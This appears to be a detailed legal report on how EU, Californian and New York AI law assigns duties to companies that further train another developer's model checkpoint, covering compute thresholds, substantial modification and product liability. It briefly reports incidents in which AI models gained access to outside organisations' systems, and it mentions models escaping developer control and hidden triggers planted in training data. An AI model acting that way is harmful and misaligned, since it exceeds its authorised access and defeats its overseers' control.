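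The AI Office is publicly known to have questioned two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, about incidents in the summer in which their models gained access to outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that it did so after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes the same approach, in which the AI Office starts with technical discussions and uses its formal powers if they fall short.

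On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also mentioned the Commission's strongest power: in extreme cases, it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be practical for a Forge model, which runs only on AWS, but much less effective for a model whose weights customers have already downloaded.

Slow investigations may not protect companies from fines. Under draft rules from October, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

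Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, have a right to complain about a model provider that breaks the rules, and the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for them. A Forge customer that puts its model into a product could use this channel if Amazon documented only the finished Nova and refused to say more about the checkpoint. Such a complaint might also produce the first official view on how the rules apply to early checkpoints.

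The one-third rule appears to be unchanged, since the European Commission's online answers still repeated it in spring 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, which would suggest a new version, but the year is probably a mistake, because the Commission's own page for the guidelines gives 18 July 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) lists a review of the Act's compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission changed the 10²⁵ threshold, the fixed value for customers of systemic-risk models would change with it.

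## Substantial modification in EU law: high-risk systems and product liability

A company that stays below the one-third threshold avoids the duties of a model provider, but it may still have duties for what it builds with the model. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, and the European Commission explains that a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The term "substantial modification" belongs to the rules for systems and applies only to those that the Act classifies as high-risk. The test for it does not depend on compute.

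A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

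None of these requirements is specifically about refusing harmful requests. The provider of a hiring tool mainly has to show that the tool ranks people accurately and fairly, so the original developer's tests for bias matter more here than its tests for weapons knowledge.

### The definition in Article 3(23)

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current definition. A substantial modification has four elements:

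1. Someone changes an AI system. Retraining the model inside a system can qualify, but training a model that is not yet part of any system cannot.
2. The change comes after the system is on the market or in service. Anything earlier is ordinary development.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment.
4. The change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

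A small change can therefore be a substantial modification when a large one is not. If a company edits one paragraph of instructions so that a tool for ranking applicants also selects staff for dismissal, it has changed the tool's purpose. A provider that planned for monthly retraining could use far more compute without making a substantial modification, as long as the results stayed within the limits it had assessed.

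*Article 43*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if the same company continues to use it. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider determined and documented them in advance.

Some safety evidence from before a substantial modification may still be valid afterwards. The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on that law, does not require companies to repeat tests of aspects that a modification left unaffected. This works well for a machine that gets a new motor but keeps the same brakes. Retraining a language model, however, can change all of its weights, and the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that training on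 one subject can alter answers on others. The provider would therefore need new tests to find out which aspects were unaffected.

### How another company becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which another company can become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
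- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The first provider then stops being the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) requires it to help the new provider. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The first provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

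Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July regulation added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, so the duty clearly extends to a company that sells checkpoints. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. A developer whose weights anyone can download could hardly reach a written agreement with every user, unless the licence serves as one.

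### An employer that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer in the EU trains an early Nova checkpoint on its personnel files and builds a tool that ranks applicants for its own HR department. The AI Act Service Desk's *Employment* lists automated job matching and ranking as examples of high-risk uses. Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk category because they do only minor or preparatory work. But in a draft example, the European Commission denies this exemption to a system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. Systems that profile people are also ineligible for it, and ranking applicants by expected performance would be profiling.

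The retailer has not substantially modified anything in the Act's sense, because Amazon supplied a model and the retailer built the first AI system. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and "putting into service" includes supplying it for the company's own use. The retailer is therefore probably the provider from the start, whether it used 2% of Nova's training compute or 0.002%. It could be argued that an internal tool with no name is not put into service "under its own name".

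As the provider, the retailer must set up a quality management system, register the tool in an EU database and keep its documentation for ten years. It carries out the conformity assessment itself, because the Act does not require an outside body for recruitment tools. To do this properly, it would need information from Amazon about the checkpoint, and a service card for the finished Nova would not be enough.

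| What the retailer has to cover | What it would need from the original developer |
|---|---|
| Data | Sources and languages of the pre-training text, what the developer filtered out, and known biases |
| Risk management | Known limitations and failure modes of the checkpoint itself |
| Accuracy and robustness | Test results for the checkpoint, and access to repeat the tests |
| Technical documentation | The exact checkpoint, and which training stages it had and had not been through |

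The retailer also has to examine its own data. Personnel files describe only people the company hired, so the model learns nothing from them about good applicants the company turned away. Checking whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic or religious group may require sensitive personal data. The Act allows the use of such data under strict conditions, including that no other party receives or accesses it. Since a Forge model runs only on AWS, the retailer would need legal advice on whether its cloud provider counts as another party.

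The retailer would probably also be a model provider if its training exceeded the one-third threshold, even if it never sold the model. The Commission treats internal use of a general-purpose model as placing it on the market if the use affects people's rights, as ranking job applicants does.

### Variations that bring in Article 25

Suppose instead that a software vendor builds the tool from the checkpoint, assesses it and sells it to the retailer. The vendor is the provider, and the retailer is a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. If the retailer puts its own brand on the tool, it becomes the provider by the first route, though a contract can allocate the duties differently.

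Schnurr gives an example of the second route. A vendor has assessed a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes together are likely to be a substantial modification. Schnurr finds smaller changes harder to classify:

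- using the tool for every job the company advertises
- retraining it regularly on the last twelve months of applications, which might shift results between demographic groups
- adjusting the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings
- installing a vendor's update that replaces the underlying general-purpose model

The last case is the most relevant to early checkpoints. A vendor could replace a finished Nova with a model built from an early checkpoint, and the tool might look the same to the retailer. The vendor would still be the provider, and it would need a new assessment if it had not planned for the swap and the new model affected compliance, for example by ranking some groups lower.

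The third route applies to a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant and builds a CV-ranking tool on it. Schnurr is less sure that it applies to HR staff who only ask an assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates, because a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may shift some of this responsibility to sellers of general-purpose systems. Under the draft, such a system would be high-risk if its seller presented it as broadly applicable and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The seller would then already be the high-risk provider, and the third route would not apply. A seller whose advertising showed the system screening CVs could not avoid this by ruling out recruitment in its terms of service.

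Article 25(2) does not require a seller to help if it has excluded high-risk uses. Article 25(4) contains no such exemption, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether the seller could still have to help as a supplier. The supplier of an early checkpoint provides a model, not a system, so Article 25(4) would be the relevant rule from the start.

### Choosing changes that stay below the line

The definition gives companies some control over what counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr notes that the breadth of the first assessment is a strategic choice for the provider, since a broad one leaves fewer changes that require a new assessment.

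Companies can also choose between technical methods. A retailer that wants its hiring tool to favour applicants with unbroken careers could retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or adjust the vendor's settings. All three might harm people who took time off to raise children, but adjusting the settings looks most like ordinary use. If regulators judged changes by the method used, companies would have a reason to pick the one that avoided a new assessment. A company could also divide one large change into a dozen small ones to avoid an assessment.

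Schnurr wrote the study for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, with support or input from members including Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com (an early Forge customer). The conclusions are Schnurr's own. Schnurr mainly recommends that the AI Office judge changes largely by their effects, such as new functions, new risks, or significant differences in performance, bias or robustness. Schnurr also proposes sorting changes by where they occur (the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation) and publishing examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical software does. Numerical thresholds could help, but should not favour one technology over another.

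This approach would suit early checkpoints better than a compute threshold does, because missing safeguards would be a reason to look more closely even if the customer had done very little training.

Schnurr also wants routine updates to remain exempt, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. The AI Office could require periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though Schnurr warns that this would raise companies' costs. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models leave open whether successive rounds of training add up in this way.

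Other cases are difficult because nobody modifies the system that becomes riskier. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor recalibrates a tool that scores patients' risk before surgery. A second vendor's tool uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward, and may now work less well. Schnurr asks for guidance on such combinations, and on AI agents that drift into high-risk tasks without anyone deciding to use them that way. Schnurr also asks for clearer rules on testing new versions with real users and for consistent definitions across EU product laws.

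The July regulation, adopted after the study, partly met another of Schnurr's requests by listing what the original provider has to hand over. But the Act still does not seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the original provider may not know that it has a successor to help.

### The position in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU's reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published one of the planned standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

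Systems already in lawful use when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The retailer could introduce its tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it left the design alone. Rebuilding the tool on a newer checkpoint would probably end the exemption, but the regulation does not define how much change is significant.

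National authorities will generally supervise a tool like the retailer's, while the Commission supervises Amazon's model. The AI Office takes over supervision of a system, with some exceptions, only when the same company or group developed both the system and the model.

The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to a list of planned guidance reprinted in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. No draft of either seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In its May draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, the Commission only restates the three routes in Article 25(1) and promises more detail later. Spain's AI authority, AESIA, has a guide to conformity assessment with a section on substantial modification.

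### Product liability after 9 December 2026

The AI Act does not give injured people a right to compensation, so they have to claim under other laws, including the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Under both directives, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

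The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not mention AI models separately, but a model inside a system would presumably count as a component, since components can be intangible. The directive excludes free and open-source software if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

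The retailer's rejected applicants would gain little from the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used purely for professional purposes. It does not cover discrimination or financial loss alone, so an applicant whom the tool ranked unfairly would have to rely on equality or data protection law.

Suppose instead that a company trains an early checkpoint on its technical manuals and sells an assistant that controls home boilers. The assistant turns off a safety cut-out, and carbon monoxide injures a family. The directive covers this kind of harm. The family would have a harder case if the assistant had only given them bad advice, because the recitals exclude information as such. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product.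 It is unclear whether courts would treat a chatbot's answer as information or as the output of defective software.

### When a modifier is liable as the manufacturer

The boiler company is liable as a manufacturer because it developed the assistant and sells it as its own product. The directive also makes a company liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts the result on the market or into service.

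If product safety law already defines a substantial modification, the directive uses that definition. For high-risk AI systems, this is presumably Article 3(23). For other products, the modification must meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

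A company that spent a few dollars training a finished assistant to stop refusing requests, and then sold the result, could meet both conditions even though this training would fall far below the one-third threshold.

Under the directive, a modification is not "outside the original manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. Through Forge, Amazon sells checkpoints specifically for further training, approves each customer and supplies the training recipes. If a court treated the checkpoint as a product and the customer's training as a modification of it, the modification might therefore count as within Amazon's control. The customer would be liable as the manufacturer of its own assistant either way, but Amazon would find it harder to argue that its responsibility ended when it handed over the checkpoint.

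### What the original developer is still liable for

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the final product if the component made that product defective. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the final product. An original developer's liability therefore depends largely on whether the checkpoint itself was defective.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the manufacturer presents it and how people can be expected to use it. A checkpoint that its developer openly sells as unfinished is probably not defective just because it does not refuse requests. The table gives the likely results for the boiler assistant, though no court has yet ruled on such a case.

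| Cause of the accident | Original developer | Boiler company |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not train the assistant to reject dangerous commands | Probably not liable, if it disclosed that the checkpoint had no safety tuning | Liable |
| The company's manuals contained a mistake | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Someone had planted a hidden trigger in the developer's pre-training data | Probably liable | Liable |
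| The developer wrongly described the checkpoint as safety-tuned | Probably liable | Liable |

The boiler company is liable in every case because the manufacturer of a finished product is also liable for defects in its components. A company that modifies someone else's finished product has an additional defence if the defect is in a part that the modification did not affect. This is easy to show for a car with new seats, but much harder for a model whose weights have all changed.

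When both companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either. A contract cannot take away that right, though it can usually settle how the companies divide the cost. AWS's indemnity would not help the boiler company because it covers only intellectual property claims. A company buying an early checkpoint would need a separate clause on injuries. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses how contracts can allocate responsibility under the AI Act.

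If the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order either company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The boiler company would therefore want the checkpoint's test results and training history before it sells the assistant. It may be unable to get them after an accident, when Amazon could be a co-defendant.

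The two companies may also fall under different directives. If Amazon placed a checkpoint on the market before 9 December 2026 and the boiler company launches its assistant in 2027, the new directive covers the assistant, but the 1985 directive may still govern Amazon's liability for the checkpoint. The 1985 directive does not mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it applies to software supplied online.

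## California and New York: who counts as a frontier developer

California and New York each have a law for developers of the most powerful AI models. Both laws apply only above 10²⁶ operations of training compute, ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. How they affect a customer building on an early checkpoint depends mostly on whether the original developer's compute counts towards that threshold.

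### The definitions in SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the text. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

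Three definitions decide who has duties:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
- A frontier developer has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the same threshold.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

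A pre-trained checkpoint is a foundation model even if it was never trained to refuse requests, because the definition doesn't require a model to be finished. But a checkpoint saved before training passed 10²⁶ operations is not yet a frontier model, even if the finished version will be.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
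| Reporting critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about following its own framework |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes, and it must comply with it |
| Summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the state | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
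| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

At $2 an hour for a processor that does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Few companies spend that much on training one model, so it matters a lot whether somebody else's compute counts toward a customer's total.

### A customer who adds 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells access to the checkpoint. A customer then trains it for another 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 million on the same assumptions.

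2 × 10²⁶ + 10²⁴ = 2.01 × 10²⁶

The customer's model is almost certainly a frontier model, because SB 53 counts the compute for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It is less clear whether the customer is a frontier developer.

The argument that the customer is a frontier developer depends on reading two definitions together. A frontier developer's computing power has to meet the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those specifications include the original training run. They also refer to modifications of "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same company trained it. On this total-compute reading, the customer starts with the checkpoint's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is over the threshold before it trains anything.

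The opposite argument relies on the words "the person has used, or intends to use". The customer used 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold, and the original developer used the rest. If inherited compute counted, those words would add very little, because anyone who had trained a frontier model would already satisfy them. A defender of the total-compute reading could reply that the phrase still matters for a developer that has started a large run but not yet reached 10²⁶ FLOP, though this explains "intends to use" better than "has used".

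The law's stated purpose also supports this own-compute reading. In its findings, the Legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that further legislation may be needed if their models become dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers shortly before the bill passed, describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the committee's analysis of *SB 1047*, that bill had a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 30 times what this customer uses. SB 53 has no such threshold. Lawmakers may have meant to leave modifiers out, or may have thought the cumulative total already covered them.

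The own-compute reading fits the wording better, but it may leave nobody required to report on the model of a customer that is not a frontier developer, because the original developer's report covers only what that developer deployed. A company that has already trained its own frontier model is a frontier developer on either reading. It must report when it deploys a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and the law does not expressly require the company to have built that model. An AI lab that lightly customised a rival's checkpoint could therefore have to report, while a bank that did the same would not.

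On the total-compute reading, a customer with revenue below $500 million would have to publish a basic transparency report if it offered the model to others, but would face no civil penalty for failing to. A larger customer would need a full safety framework describing, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights, even though a Nova Forge customer never holds the weights. A customer that kept the model in-house would not have to publish the transparency report, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, but a larger customer would still need the framework.

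### Commentary on downstream developers

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the base model's compute, and answers that the statute "seems to say yes". JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, also defines a frontier developer by cumulative compute. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the threshold as including later fine-tuning. Counting compute this way determines when a model crosses the threshold, but not which company is then its frontier developer.

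Curl sees problems whether or not inherited compute counts. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If inherited compute counts, fine-tuning one of them for customer service might make Airbnb a frontier developer. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used for Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily check whether it had. If inherited compute does not count, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could build near-frontier products on open weights with little oversight.

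Cursor's models so far are a weaker example than they appear, because neither Composer 2 nor Composer 2.5 would be a frontier model on either reading. The earlier estimates for both are below 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even with Moonshot's share included. The larger successor that Cursor and SpaceXAI are training from scratch would probably be a frontier model, and the compute would be their own.

As a compromise, Curl suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft. This would exempt Airbnb, but it would also exempt a drug company that trained an early checkpoint on its chemistry archive, even though the company's model may need testing more than most.

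Curl expects California's Department of Technology to settle the matter, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. Lawmakers removed an earlier provision that let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the Assembly committee. The department's recommendations must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Inherited compute makes both the prediction and the verification difficult unless the original developers disclose their totals.

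### When a model needs a new transparency report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase. Each large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, so one company could use added compute and another could use scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so they do not have to publish a criterion.

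The basic report covers the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. This information need not show a buyer whether the model refuses harmful requests. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing the same information is enough.

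### What the seller of a checkpoint must publish

Selling access to a checkpoint trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP probably counts as deploying a frontier model. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification", and one customer is enough. There is an exception for giving a third party access for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exception seems to be for contractors and testers who help a developer with its own model. A seller could argue that its customers are developing the model, but the word "modification" would have little effect if the exception covered every customer who trains a model further.

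If the developer offers the checkpoint before the finished model, the checkpoint is a new frontier model and the report is due then. It is less clear whether the checkpoint needs its own report if the finished model is already on sale with one. The checkpoint came first, so it is hard to call it a modified version of the finished model. The developer might argue that both are versions of one model and that one report is enough, but the two would differ in their intended uses, their restrictions, and any risk assessment that depended on refusals. A separate report, or a separate part of the system card, would be safer.

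SB 53 does not directly require a developer to state that a checkpoint lacks safety tuning, but its ban on misleading statements may have that effect. A developer could be making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk if it sold a checkpoint with the finished model's results and did not mention that those results depended on refusals the checkpoint never learned. It would have a defence if it had acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

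Large frontier developers must also follow their own frameworks. If a company such as Amazon promises to test its frontier models before deployment, and selling a checkpoint counts as deployment, it could face a penalty for skipping the test. Before SB 53, such a promise was voluntary.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original version lacked "adequate specificity".

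The original Act combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a minimum compute cost of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the Act also covered smaller models distilled from large ones. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits the cost minimum and the distillation clause. It uses California's definitions almost word for word, so the same two readings apply to the customer who adds 10²⁴ FLOP.

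Without the distillation clause, a company could train a small model to imitate a frontier model and probably stay outside both laws. The small model would be separate from the large one, not a modification of it, so the large model's compute would not obviously count. Curl suggests that regulators may need to count that compute.

New York's law differs from California's in several ways that matter to customers and their suppliers:

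- "Person" includes a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". A regulator might argue that a developer and its customer form such a group and add their compute together, though an ordinary sale of access seems too loose an arrangement.
- A large frontier developer accused of causing harm may argue that somebody else was responsible. The seller of a checkpoint could point to the customer's training.
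- Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of those that have filed. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes.
- The office can make rules to implement the Act, so it could clarify how to treat inherited compute without waiting for new legislation.

New York's RAISE Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

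### Colorado's repealed definition

Colorado took a different approach in its 2024 AI Act, which concerned discrimination by high-risk systems. A company that made an "intentional and substantial modification" to an AI system would have become a developer with its own duties. Any deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination would have qualified, so a small amount of training could have been enough.

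Colorado repealed the Act before that definition took effect, after complaints from industry and the federal government (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). Its replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, mainly requires transparency when automated tools materially influence important decisions about consumers. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

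### The federal position in December 2026

No federal statute yet displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* lists President Trump's executive order challenging state AI laws among the pressures on Colorado. An executive order can direct federal agencies to oppose state laws but cannot repeal them. Six months after Trump warned the states, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

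Two proposals in Congress would override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*) and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be obvious candidates to be overridden. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

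Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the differences between states to continue but think a federal standard is possible. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and the office does not seem to have brought a public case so far.

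### A total or a share

The EU compares the customer's compute with the original developer's, while California and New York set a fixed threshold for total compute. The table applies each method to four customers. The third is roughly based on Composer 2, and the other three are hypothetical.

| Original compute | Customer adds | EU: above one third of the original? | States, total compute: above 10²⁶? | States, own compute: above 10²⁶? |
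|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | No (0.5%) | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | Yes (40%) | Yes | No |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes (300%) | No | No |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | No (27.5%) | Yes | Yes |

Under the EU's method, a customer becomes less likely to be responsible as the original model gets larger, because the same amount of additional training is a smaller share of the original compute. Counting total compute has the opposite effect, since even a light modification of a very large model is covered. This suits laws about catastrophic risk, which probably depends more on the model's capabilities than on who did most of the training. But a company that fine-tuned a model for an afternoon would have the same status as one that spent $100 million on training.

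Counting total compute also works better for a chain of companies. In the earlier example, three companies each add 30%, and none exceeds the EU's threshold. If the first model used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the running total reaches 6.5, then 8.5, then 11 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the last company is a frontier developer on the total-compute reading. To know that, it would need the compute figures of every company before it. The European Commission provides fixed values for modifiers that cannot find out or estimate the original compute, but neither state has an equivalent.

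## Proposals to divide duties between original and downstream developers

The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the Californian and New York laws assign duties based on compute. Some researchers would instead assign them based on which company can find and reduce the risks. The most detailed proposal is in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who modifies another company's model, including a company that only builds software around it.

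### How modification raises risk

Williams and colleagues write that a downstream developer can make a model more dangerous by weakening its safeguards or by making it more capable. Either can happen by accident. For example, a company might train a model for a legitimate purpose and give it a skill that attackers can also use.

Such improvements can be cheap. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques such as fine-tuning and teaching a model to use tools. Most improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

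Williams and colleagues concede that verified examples of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The case for new duties therefore relies mostly on experiments that show what could happen.

An early checkpoint has few safeguards to weaken, so much of the risk comes from what the original developer sold.

### Three options

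Governments could put duties on downstream developers themselves, for example by requiring them to register with an authority, document changes, test the modified model, add safeguards and report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification. But it would have to supervise thousands of companies, many of them small and without full access to the model they modify.

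Alternatively, governments could require original developers to reduce the risks from other companies' modifications. There are far fewer original developers, and they usually have more money and expertise. But the regulator might be unable to act against a customer who built a dangerous model anyway. Original developers might also forbid useful modifications to protect themselves, or set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid them to do themselves.

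The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law applies. Tort law includes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, so it can cover risks that nobody thought to regulate. However, it applies only after someone has been harmed, and victims may struggle to prove that a developer was careless.

### What original developers could do

Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of duty for original developers. The table shows how these duties apply to a seller that hosts the customer's model, as Amazon does with Nova Forge, and to a seller that gives the customer the weights.

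| Duty | Seller that hosts the model | Seller that hands over the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test what modifications could do | Can test before and during the customer's use | Can test before handing over the weights |
| Vet customers | Can vet every customer | Can vet the first recipient, but not people who receive copies |
| Limit modifications | Can block training that exceeds the limits | Can only forbid it in a contract |
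| Monitor customers | Can monitor training and use, if the contract allows | Cannot do so directly |
| Leave a safety margin, or "buffer" | Can base it on the training it permits | Must allow for training it cannot control |
| Set licence terms | Can enforce them by suspending access | Must find violations and go to court |
| Share information | Can do so | Can do so |

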